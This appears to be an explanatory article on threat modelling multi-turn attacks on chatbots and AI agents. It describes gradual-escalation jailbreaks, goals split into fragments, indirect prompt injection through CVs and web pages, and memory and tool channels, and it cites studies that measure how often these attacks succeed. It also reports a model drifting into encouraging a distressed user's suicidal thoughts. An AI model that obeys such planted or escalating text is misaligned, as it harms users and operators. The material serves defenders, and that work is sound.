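# Conversation as an attack surface: threat modelling multi-turn interactions with chatbots and AI agents

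## What a model reads at each turn and what counts as an attack

A chatbot consists of a large language model, which is a program that continues text, and an application that passes messages between the model and a person. The model answers each message using everything already in the conversation. This makes chatbots useful, but it also lets an attacker take a request the model would refuse if it were made outright and spread it over several messages that each look harmless. A turn is one message to the model and the model's reply. A session is one conversation, from its first turn until someone clears the history. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker pursues an aim over several turns or sessions.

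Businesses now connect the same models to e-mail, files and payment systems, so a conversation can lead to an action as well as an answer. People who defend or assess these systems have to decide which conversations to worry about. Security engineers have long used threat modelling for such decisions. Before an attack happens, they write down what a system must protect and how somebody might attack it. Threat modelling a conversation requires some knowledge of what reaches the model and in what form.

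### The transcript as input

The model keeps no state between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for Claude developers, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the application sends the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI describes its text-generation requests in the same terms. The user sees one continuing conversation, but the model reads it again from the start at each turn. All the text the model reads before it writes its next reply is its context. The context usually opens with the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions.

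A user asks a quiz assistant to pick a number from one to ten, then to double it, then to name the number it started with. At the third request, the model receives the whole conversation as one piece of text. It begins with the operator's instructions, *You host a quiz, keep your answers short*, followed by the user's *Pick a number from one to ten*, the assistant's *Seven*, the user's *Double it*, the assistant's *Fourteen* and the user's *Which number did you start with?* Each part opens with a marker showing whose it is, and the text ends with an assistant marker that has nothing after it. The model writes what comes next, most likely *Seven*. The transcript is the only record of that number, so if the application had changed *Seven* to *Four* and *Fourteen* to *Eight* before sending the third request, the model would most likely have answered *Four*.

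Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running models, likewise describes any chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes, and the markers are tokens too. If an application leaves off the final marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

Anthropic tells developers that the earlier assistant messages in a request need not come from Claude and that developers can write them themselves. Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject requests that end in a partial reply for the model to continue, but developers can still insert invented complete replies earlier in the conversation. Anyone who can edit the stored transcript can therefore change what the model appears to have said.

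Providers also offer to store the history for developers, but the model still depends on it. Even when a developer sends only a reference to the previous response, OpenAI bills all the earlier text in the chain as input.

Many current models write out some reasoning before they reply, and this reasoning is often dropped from the record in later turns. OpenAI (2025), in its guide to the text format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, tells developers to discard the reasoning once the model has given a final answer, except where the model is using tools. The next request then contains the earlier reply without the reasoning behind it, so any doubts expressed only in the reasoning are lost. For models that support it, OpenAI now has a setting that carries reasoning forward from all turns.

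The markers also label each piece of text with a role, and developers train models to give some roles more authority than others. In the gpt-oss format, system messages rank highest, followed by the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the assistant's own text and tool output. Models apply this learned ranking unevenly. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models infer who is speaking largely from how a text sounds, even when the label gives a different role.

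### Safety training and refusal

A model first trained on text from across the internet picks up harmful abilities along with useful ones. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual remedy in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Developers train the model further on a small, carefully written set of good replies. People then compare pairs of the model's replies, and the developers train a second model to predict which reply people prefer. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot until it writes replies that the second model scores highly. After this training, the chatbot will usually refuse a dangerous request. The refusal is text like any other reply. Training has made it likely in that context but may not have removed the underlying ability. NIST notes that attackers try to recover abilities that this training was meant to curb.

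Many operators also add filters outside the model. Some refusals are explicitly marked, which helps defenders. Anthropic's interface, for example, marks a refused request and identifies the policy category that triggered the refusal. A model can also decline in ordinary words, and then the operator has to recognise the refusal from the text.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an attack in which the person talking to the model tries to get output that the model's safety rules forbid. For example, a teenager might ask a children's storytelling app, which must never swear, to play a foul-mouthed pirate. NIST lists role-play among the techniques that bring a model's tendency to follow instructions into conflict with its safety training.

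In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text the model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. Security researchers call an injection indirect when the text arrives through a document, as it does here, or through a tool or another agent. The recruiter is both the user and the victim, and the candidate never talks to the model, so a defence that treats only the user as a possible attacker misses this attack.

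Some attacks are both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. The teenager could put the pirate request on a web page and ask the storytelling app to summarise the page. This is a jailbreak because the user is still after forbidden output, and an indirect prompt injection because the instructions arrive inside a document. A filter that checks only what the user types would check the request for a summary but not the instructions on the page.

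Sources use the term "jailbreak" differently, which matters when comparing figures. NIST treats a jailbreak as the act of the system's main user, but a Real Python glossary entry says that text planted by an outsider can also carry one. The entry also reports that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, counted jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its 2025 list. In August 2026, OWASP ranked prompt injection as the top risk in language-model applications for the third year running, although recorded incidents are relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The ranking reflects what practitioners fear most and is poor evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

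Both kinds of attack exploit the single stream of text described above. NIST compares the weakness to SQL injection, in which somebody types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C agrees that the two look similar but thinks the comparison is a dangerous guide to defence. A database treats commands and data differently, so a programmer can write a query that prevents anything a visitor types from running as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fix the weakness completely. The two accounts agree about the cause, but David C's is safer for planning because it does not lead defenders to wait for a fix that may never come.

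### What an agent adds

An agent is a model that can act through tools, such as by sending a message, running code or paying money. The model writes a request in a set form, and the application carries it out and adds the result to the context for the model to read. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a short note that it needs the weather tool, then a request naming the city. The application looks up the weather and sends everything back to the model, from the operator's instructions to the new line reporting sunshine, and the model continues from there. A single message from the user can set off many such rounds, and each one may bring in text that neither the user nor the operator wrote.

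Many agents also have memory that outlasts a session. The application saves notes or whole conversations and adds them to the context later. OpenAI, for instance, lets developers reuse a stored conversation across sessions and devices. Clearing the chat window may not delete this memory, so a sentence from an earlier session can still affect what the agent does days later.

Text can also come from peer agents, which are other agents that exchange messages with the one being defended. Their messages enter the context like any other text and carry their own risks. Two open standards carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, carries documents, tool descriptions, requests to use tools and the results between an AI application and outside services. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, carries tasks, messages and finished work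 between agents that different organisations may have built.

### Four questions, and why a list cannot answer them

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put something in or get something out. For a simple chatbot, it is little more than the message box and the reply. For an agent, it includes every document, tool result, stored note and peer message that reaches the context, and every tool the agent acts through.

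A threat model of that surface sets out what there is to protect, from whom, through which channels an attacker could reach it, and what would show that the protection had failed.

The recruiter's CV scorer is a small example. The recruiter wants to protect a shortlist that reflects the candidates' merits. The potential attackers are candidates, who have an obvious motive but can reach the system only through the text of the CVs they upload, including text that a human reader would not see. Protection has failed if a candidate gets an interview when a person reading the visible CV against the same criteria would have rejected them. The recruiter can check for this by having a person rescore a sample of the approved CVs.

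NIST's four categories of attackers' aims help to check such answers for gaps. The aims are disrupting a service, making it produce wrong results, extracting private information and enabling misuse. The CV example covers only wrong results. A recruiter who went through the other three would notice that the system also holds every applicant's personal details.

The question about failure is the easiest to leave vague. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, observes that whether a jailbreak succeeds depends on the threat model, the number of attempts allowed, the evaluator and the defences in place. A claim that a model resisted an attack therefore means little unless it specifies all of these. Finding failures also requires records. David C recommends working out in advance what an attacker might want and what normal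 use looks like, then logging enough to distinguish attacks from normal use, possibly including the model's full input and output and its use of tools.

Many operators instead begin with a list of forbidden messages, which is a weak defence even against a single message because, as David C points out, attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways to get past a filter for known bad phrases. A list has a further problem when the harm lies in a sequence of messages. *Temporal Context Awareness* (Kulkarni and Namer, 2025) describes attackers who build up context through turns that seem benign and so evade detectors that examine one turn at a time.

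Better wording would not fix the list, as the quiz assistant shows. Suppose the host may give hints about a secret word but must never reveal it. A player asks whether the first letter comes before N in the alphabet, then keeps halving the remaining range. Five yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one letter out of twenty-six, because five answers can distinguish 2⁵ = 32 cases, so twenty-five questions are enough for a five-letter word. The player never asks for the word, so a ban on asking for it would not stop them. The operator could ban questions about the alphabet, but that would also stop an honest player who wants a single hint. The same question can be a fair request for a hint in one session and the last step of an extraction in another, and a rule that checks only the message must treat both the same way.

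## Why harmless-looking messages can add up to a harmful answer

A teenager using the storytelling app that must never swear asks for a story about a pirate crew, then for a quarrel between the captain and the cook, then for the quarrel to sound more like real sailors, and finally for the same scene again but angrier. The teenager never asks for swearing, but by the last message the model is continuing a transcript full of furious sailors, and a swear word is likely to come next.

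Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that could steer a model in this way. A multi-turn attack can also help the attacker without steering, by putting more text in front of the model and allowing more tries. Defenders need to know which of these makes an attack succeed, because the remedies differ. An operator could cap the conversation's length to limit the text and count refusals to detect retries. If the attack depends on the content of earlier messages, the defence has to assess the messages together.

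### Earlier turns change how the model reads a request

As a model processes text, it converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, that carries much of what the model has computed so far. Harmful and harmless requests tend to produce different representations. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), a study of agents, describes a common way to measure the difference. Researchers average the representations of many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other to get a "refusal direction". The position of a new request along this direction shows how strongly the features linked to refusal are present, and shifting the model's representations along it can induce or suppress a refusal.

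Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, used a related method to examine gradual escalation, in which each message goes slightly further than the one before and builds on the model's replies. They took five conversations that had drawn a forbidden answer from a small Llama 3 model, kept the final answer fixed, and varied how many of the preceding turns they gave the model with it. They then labelled each token of the answer using a classifier trained on the representations of 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single exchanges. The share of "harmful" labels usually fell sharply when they added one earlier turn and tended to keep falling as they added more. It rose again when they replaced the history with a blunt statement of the goal. Since the answer was the same every time, these changes must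 have come from the text before it.

Five conversations with one small model are weak evidence, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that their classifier may have detected some other difference between single exchanges and long conversations. *GRAF* (2025), which presents an attack, reports a similar but small shift across 157 pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

The effect extends beyond harmful answers. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. This happened with statements about the conversation's subject, while representations of general knowledge mostly did not change. A defender who interrupted the conversation with unrelated test questions might therefore miss this change.

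Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same harmful goals and finds that prompts which look benign alone become effective in a dialogue. However, a separate attack tool wrote the single-turn prompts, so part of the difference in effectiveness may come from the tool.

### The model's own replies as precedent

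Each reply joins the context, where it can act as a precedent. Once the app has written one coarse line, a second fits the story. The clearest evidence that models rely on their earlier replies comes from ordinary tasks with no attacker. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), simulated users gave 15 models the details of a task bit by bit. Average performance across six kinds of task was 39% lower than when the models received everything at once. The models guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early and then relied on it too heavily.

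*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop in performance more to unclear requests than to the model's reliance on its earlier replies. The simulated users never corrected the model's wrong assumptions, so its interpretation of their requests drifted further from what they meant. Much of the lost performance returned when another component rewrote the users' messages to make their intentions clear. Under either explanation, an early misreading persists unless somebody corrects it, and an attacker has no reason to do so.

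Evidence from actual attacks is mixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues hid the model's earlier replies while it processed the final answer. The share of "harmful" labels rose in some conversations, which suggests that the replies had been making the answer look benign, but it barely changed in others. The results were nearly identical when they put the whole history into a single user message, with no marker attributing any of it to the model. The text of the replies therefore seems to matter regardless of which speaker it is attributed to. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models infer who is speaking largely from how a text sounds, so the model may still have identified the replies as its own without the markers.

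### Standing instructions, and drift with no attacker

The system prompt makes up a smaller share of the context with every turn, and many people suspect that its influence shrinks too. Most of the research is on a related effect, persona drift, in which a model gradually moves away from the character its provider gave it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

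In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how models' internal representations drift during conversation. They first recorded these representations while three open models played 275 characters. The representations varied mainly along one axis. At the assistant end were roles such as consultant and reviewer, which resemble the models' default manner, and at the other end were roles such as bard and ghost. The researchers then had other models pose as ordinary users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical talk about AI, although nobody was trying to jailbreak them. In a separate case study, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts in a simulated user who was in distress.

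The measurements suggest that a model's place on the line depended mostly on what the user had just said, rather than on a gradual weakening over the conversation. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the line, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. In one conversation, practical how-to questions brought a model back towards its usual manner. The history still matters because it shapes what the user says next. Lu and colleagues gave the three models no system prompt in these conversations, so their results concern the character that training produced and cannot show that an operator's instructions lose force.

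Drift makes harmful answers more likely. Lu and colleagues opened 2,750 conversations in which the model played some role, then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. The model answered harmfully more often when its opening reply lay further from the assistant end, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" lay about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Role-play jailbreaks succeeded less often when the researchers pushed the models' representations back towards the assistant end, so the link is at least partly causal.

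*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of 23 models from 10 organisations, reports substantial drift in some models during long coding sessions, again with no attacker. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed stable in coding, but the *ContextEcho* sessions were far longer, with measurements at up to 1,500 agent steps, and the drift was mainly in how models described themselves and in their tone. Some models drifted almost immediately and one hardly at all. Compacting the context, which replaces older text with something shorter, did not reliably undo the drift, but inserting a single "anchor" for the intended manner largely did. This fits the finding that recent text has the most influence, and it gives operators a reason to repeat important instructions late in a session, although restoring a model's tone may not restore its refusals.

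### Explicit requests and goals in pieces

Training may be another cause. If developers mostly teach and test refusal with single, explicit requests, a model may learn to recognise those requests but miss the same aim in another form. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a version of their Llama model with circuit breakers, an extra round of training meant to interrupt harmful output. In earlier tests, unfamiliar single-turn attacks on this version had succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Automated escalation succeeded in 54.2% of attempts, compared with 64.2% on the model without circuit breakers. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet*, from 2024, reports a similar contrast between automated single-turn attacks, which had single-digit success rates, and multi-turn attacks by people, which succeeded over 70% of the time.

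Both comparisons vary more than the number of turns. The automated attacker in the circuit-breaker test could take ten turns and go back ten times to try another path, and the 2024 comparison was between skilled human attackers and software. A cleaner test would keep the goal and the attacker's effort the same and vary only how the goal is presented.

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They gave 15 models 100 harmful requests, each presented either whole or as two to four fragments, none of which stated the full request. This material appeared alone or among 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from books, and was always followed by the same neutral question. A response counted as safe unless an automated judge gave it the top score for fulfilling the harmful goal.

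| How the goal appeared | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 100% safe | 96% safe | 95% safe |
| Fragments | 55% safe | 43% safe | 42% safe |

A model that was merely confused by the fragments would have failed to help and been counted as safe, so confusion does not explain the unsafe answers. Fu and colleagues also cut harmless goals into the same kinds of pieces, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reassembled at least 95% of them correctly at every length. With harmful goals in the most demanding arrangement, the same model was safe only 40% of the time at 64,000 tokens. It could evidently work out what the pieces added up to, yet it often did not refuse goals it would have refused if they were stated plainly.

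More reasoning before the reply made responses safer. In the longest contexts, the larger gpt-oss-120b gave safe responses 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. The smaller model's written reasoning suggests that more effort helped it recognise the harm. At 16,000 tokens, 73% of its responses at low effort came from combining the pieces without recognising the result as harmful, compared with 13% at high effort. Extra safety training also helped, but it led to more refusals of harmless prompts. One method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses to fragments from 34% to 82%, but also raised its refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts from under 2% to 41%.

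Fu and colleagues put every fragment into a single input, so their experiment tests the effect of dividing a goal without the effect of a conversation. In a real conversation, the attacker can also collect harmless answers and combine them without the model's help. The player who halves the alphabet to find the quiz host's secret word does this. A model that reasons carefully about the whole session may still catch the attack if the attacker asks all the questions in that session.

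### Length

The experiment with fragments gives little support to the simplest alternative to these accounts, that a longer context weakens refusal whatever the text contains. Adding 64,000 tokens of text lowered safety by only five points when the request was whole. Dividing the request lowered safety by 45 points before the researchers had added any text, and the extra length then lowered it by another 13.

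*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested length more directly by giving four models harmful agent tasks along with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper gives the end point as about 10% in one place and about half the original rate in another. The fall did not make the model more useful to an attacker, because at 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete harmless tasks either. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the added refusals in other models.

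Most multi-turn attacks are far shorter than padding on this scale and often succeed within five or ten turns. Length is a concern for agents that work for hours, but it cannot explain why a short chat succeeds where a direct request fails.

### Repeated tries

Retries are harder to dismiss. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent. All *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

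1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (*p* = 0.05) and the attacker makes 20 independent attempts (*k* = 20), the chance that they all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once about 64% of the time, even if every attempt is a fresh session and no message steers the model towards a harmful answer.

Many comparisons between single-turn and multi-turn attacks ignore the extra attempts that extra turns allow. For example, *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 35% success in one turn and 86% in five, but five independent tries at 35% would reach about 88%. The figures therefore don't show whether steering the conversation helped. Extra turns, retries and restarts all let an attacker abandon a failing approach and search for a better one, which is why the benchmark *MT-JailBench* (2026) calls for evaluations to report and control attack budgets.

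The formula can also overstate an attacker's chances. It assumes that every harmful goal is equally hard, but an average success rate of 5% could mean that five goals in a hundred always succeed and the rest never do. Twenty tries at each goal would then still yield 5%. Real sets of goals lie between these extremes, so putting an average rate into the formula gives an upper limit for simple repetition. An attacker who learns from each refusal can exceed that limit, while one who keeps repeating a request as refusals accumulate in the conversation may fall far below it.

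### The order of the messages

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods, reports two experiments designed to separate these explanations. One compared three ways of pursuing the same 100 harmful goals. A direct attacker asked outright. A persistent attacker repeated the request up to ten times in the same conversation, rewording it slightly after each refusal. An escalating attacker began with safe, related topics and moved gradually towards the goal, also within ten turns. The success rate is the share of goals for which GPT-4o judged at least one response to be a jailbreak. The last column of the table gives the ceiling for ten independent direct tries, which was calculated by applying the retry formula to the direct rate, not measured in the experiment.

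| Model | Direct request | Persistence | Gradual escalation | Ceiling for ten independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.82 | nearly 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Persistence hardly helped, although it made the conversation about as long as escalation did. This is good evidence that neither length nor repeated asking within one session explains why escalation works. On GPT-4o, ten independent tries could have reached a 72% success rate, but ten tries in the same conversation reached 18%. Some goals were probably much harder than others, and earlier refusals in the transcript probably made further refusals more likely.

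The experiment does not rule out that retrying in fresh sessions would work as well as escalation. Escalation did about as well as the ceiling for ten such retries on Llama-3, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, and worse than the ceiling on DeepSeek-V3. Actual retries would probably succeed less often than the ceiling, perhaps far less often, but Li and colleagues did not run that comparison. The ceiling for Llama-3.3-70B is also rough because it is based on five successes out of a hundred goals.

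Escalation differs from persistence in the content of the messages as well as their order. In the other experiment, which focused more closely on order, the attacker asked a series of less harmful questions before each of 50 harmful final questions. The earlier questions had already been graded for malice in an existing dataset. Across a fixed number of turns, their malice either rose steadily, stayed low or varied at random.

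| Model | Rising order | Low-level repetition | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Vicuna-13b | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Mistral | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| ChatGLM | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

Rising order tied for first place on three of the seven models, although Li and colleagues conclude that it was the strongest across all of them. Repetition did just as well on both Vicuna models, as did random order on Mistral. Several of the other gaps were small. Out of 50 questions per model, rising order beat random order by three on Gemma-2-9B and repetition by two on Qwen2. It had a large advantage over both alternatives only on Llama-3, with 41 successes against 23 and 24. On the Vicuna models, only random order did badly, which suggests that a gentle lead-in can matter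 even where rising order adds nothing.

### Whether the turns have to be separate

Multi-turn jailbreaks can still work when the user's messages are sent all at once, which suggests that they don't depend on the back-and-forth with the model. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with a method called M2S ("multi-turn to single-turn"). They took 537 successful jailbreak conversations from the 2024 study of human attackers, removed the model's replies and put the user's messages, in order, into one prompt. These prompts succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and outperformed the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points.

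Several features of the design favour the single prompt. Every source conversation had already worked on some model, so the test does not measure how hard such messages are to find. Ha and colleagues also tried three formats for each conversation and kept the highest score, while the original conversation got one attempt. By the retry formula, if three independent formats each succeeded 60% of the time, at least one would succeed about 94% of the time. The claim that folding a conversation into one prompt improves an attack is therefore weak. A much safer conclusion is that folded attacks often still work, at least on the 2024 models tested.

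The folded prompts contained none of the model's earlier replies, so the attacks that still worked after folding cannot have depended on those replies. Once the attacker had the messages, these attacks did not need separate turns either. Folding kept the messages in order, so the result does not show whether order matters. The result agrees with the single-message test of Bullwinkel and colleagues and with the fragments of Fu and colleagues, which also worked in a single input.

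Separate turns still help the attacker work out what to send. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took successful automated attacks, removed the earliest messages and ran the rest in a new conversation, where the model wrote fresh replies. On average, about half the messages were enough to get equally far. Among attacks that had taken two turns, more than half worked with the final message alone. The method somewhat overstates how many messages can be dropped, because it tests shortened versions of various lengths and keeps the shortest that works, even if it worked by luck. Wei and colleagues also note that the attacker may have needed the discarded turns to discover the later ones. The attacker used the model's answers to those turns to decide what to ask next.

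A limit on the number of turns would therefore slow an attacker's search but would not stop an attacker who arrives with finished messages. The early turns of an attack may also contain failed experiments, which can be useful evidence even if they did nothing to steer the model.

### Which explanation fits which models

The evidence best supports the explanation that these attacks work because of what the messages contain. Models reliably refuse a harmful goal stated in plain words, but they refuse much less reliably when they have to infer it from pieces that each look harmless. Earlier text can supply those pieces and make the last step look ordinary. Retries also raise success rates, and they account for an unknown share of many published figures. The order of the messages matters on some models, and the length of the conversation mostly makes other weaknesses worse.

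How well this account fits depends on the model. Every kind of lead-in worked on Mistral, so its results reveal little about steering. On the two Vicuna models, the kind of lead-in mattered a lot, but low-level repetition worked as well as a steady rise. Llama-3 gives the clearest evidence that rising order matters. For GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, the experiments favour escalation over persistence but cannot show how much of the gain comes from order. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

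The best evidence on newer models comes from the work on fragments, which found wide differences between them. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 was safe in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on how the fragments fitted together, while Gemini 3 Pro was safe in only 11% to 17%. Wei and colleagues also ran the same five-turn attack on older and newer models. It succeeded on 80.5% of goals with Llama-3.3-70B, 46.5% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 13.8% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Some current models are much harder to steer than those in the ordering experiments, but a low success rate does not show which mechanism makes the remaining attacks work. To find out, an evaluator could give a current model the same messages in rising order, in shuffled order and combined into one prompt, and compare each with an equal number of direct requests in fresh sessions.

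## Mapping the system and who can write into the conversation

Multi-turn attacks work mainly through what the context contains, so an analyst first needs to know who can add text to it. The analyst lists what the system must protect, diagrams how text moves through the system, and records four facts about each channel that reaches the model.

A letting agency's assistant will serve as an example. Tenants message it about repairs. It reads their tenancy documents, keeps notes on each tenant, books plumbers through an online tool and agrees times with a plumbing firm's AI agent.

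### What there is to protect

Microsoft's *Threat modeling AI*, a guide for developers, starts with assets, and its list includes user trust and the correctness of answers as well as data. Five headings cover most of what a conversation can damage:

- **Forbidden knowledge:** how to defeat the safety cut-off on a gas boiler.
- **Private data:** other tenants' phone numbers, and when they are out.
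- **Money:** the repair budget, and any promise of compensation.
- **Actions:** booking a visit or releasing a key.
- **The user's wellbeing:** a tenant who smells gas needs to hear at once that they should leave.

Records of past failures help fill in such a list. In *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, Stanley and Lettie (2024) sorted 52 incidents into ten categories of risk. The categories include leaked data, toxic language, commitments the operator never intended, and users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Some of the losses involved no attacker. Air Canada, for example, had to refund a passenger its chatbot had misinformed.

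On its security blog, Microsoft also suggests asking which actions the system should never take. The agency might answer that the assistant must never release a key to anyone except a tradesperson with a booking. With a rule that specific, the agency also knows what would count as a failure.

### Drawing the flow of text

Security engineers usually draw a system as a data-flow diagram with four kinds of element. External entities are people and outside systems, processes act on data, data stores keep it, and data flows are the arrows between them. The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, where text or data passes from a party with one level of authority to a part of the system with another.

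*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents, places two such boundaries around the model. At the first, a prompt builder assembles user messages, documents, memory and tool output into the context. At the second, a dispatcher turns the model's output into actions. The agency needs controls at both points, because a check on incoming text cannot stop a bad booking that the model has already requested.

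A diagram of a conversation also needs a loop, which many diagrams leave out. The application resends the history at every turn, so the transcript is a data store with an arrow back to the prompt builder. If the analyst draws the chat as a single arrow from tenant to model, the diagram doesn't show that a sentence from the second turn is still in the prompt at the tenth.

Microsoft advises mapping the system as it really operates, including how it assembles prompts and where a person must approve an action. An analyst can check the map by capturing a complete request to the model and tracing every passage in it to a source. Any passage that doesn't match an arrow on the map came through a channel the analyst missed.

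### Four facts about each channel

Whoever can change the words controls the text, even if someone else sends it. For example, a recruiter may upload CVs that the candidates wrote.

Model providers set general rules for how much authority each source in a conversation has, such as those described in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. An early version of those rules, quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required models to treat any instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information rather than commands. The operator has to add its own limits, for example that a tenant may request a repair but may not raise the budget.

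Only testing can establish how much authority a model gives each source of instructions in practice. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) ran 32 model configurations through 2,688 scenarios, most of which contained conflicting instructions. On average, the models followed the system prompt over a user's conflicting request 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's task over instructions in tool output only 69.6% of the time. Doing well on one did not guarantee doing well on the other. Several models also resisted unauthorised tool actions better than planted instructions to change the language or facts of a reply, so a test that uses only one kind of instruction can mislead. Each scenario had a single user turn, so the benchmark did not test how well the models resist such instructions late in a long session.

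The application can widen the gap between intended and actual authority by relabelling text from a tool as a message from the user. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen when software delegates a task or resumes a saved goal.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies attacks by how long after an attacker plants text the harm occurs. The harm may come within the same call to the model, later in the session, or in another session through stored memory. A last class covers attacks that aren't tied to any session, such as a hidden trigger trained into the model.

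Suppose the agency puts a rule in the system prompt against quoting repair prices. It then tries each of the other channels 20 times, planting an instruction there to quote a price. The results in this table are invented.

| Channel | Who controls the text | Intended authority | Rule broken | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The agency | Sets the rules | Not applicable | Until the agency edits it |
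| Tenant's messages | The tenant, or anyone holding their phone | May request repairs | 2 of 20 | One session |
| Assistant's earlier replies | The model, under the influence of everything it reads | None | 4 of 20 | One session |
| Tenancy documents | The agency, and tenants who upload letters | Information only | 6 of 20 | As long as the file exists |
| Booking tool's results | The booking company | Information only | 5 of 20 | One session |
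| Stored notes | The model, drawing on any other channel | Information only | 9 of 20 | Until someone deletes them |
| Plumbing firm's agent | The plumbing firm | May propose times | 3 of 20 | One session, or longer if the assistant makes a note |

Twenty tries are too few to rank channels with similar results, but they can reveal a gross mismatch. The agency should look at the stored notes first. Their content may come from a stranger's letter, even though they seem internal because the assistant wrote them. The model also often obeys them, and they last longer than a session. A sensible rule is to give each note no more authority than its least trusted source.

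### STRIDE and the missing sequence

Once the map exists, the analyst can use established methods to find threats on it. The most widely used is Microsoft's STRIDE, named after the initials of six kinds of threat. In the common "per element" version, the analyst considers the kinds of threat that apply to each element of the diagram.

| Threat | Elements to check | Example for the letting assistant |
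|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Entities, processes | A caller poses as the landlord |
| Tampering | Processes, stores, flows | An uploaded letter hides instructions to the assistant |
| Repudiation | Entities, processes, some stores | A tenant denies approving a visit, and the log cannot settle it |
| Information disclosure | Processes, stores, flows | A reply contains another tenant's phone number |
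| Denial of service | Processes, stores, flows | Somebody floods the assistant with long requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Processes | A tenant gets the assistant to spend as if a manager had agreed |

Suppose a tenant asks when the plumber is next coming to the building, whether the neighbour in flat 4 has to be at home, and where the plumber will collect the key. Anyone waiting for a repair might ask these questions, but a burglar could combine the answers to learn when flat 4 will be empty and how to get in.

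An analyst using STRIDE would write "information disclosure" beside the arrow for replies, and would probably add a filter for phone numbers and door codes. All three answers would pass the filter. The diagram has a single arrow for all replies, so the analyst has no reason to consider what several of them reveal together. Treating the transcript as a data store helps, because the analyst can then ask what somebody could learn from all of it.

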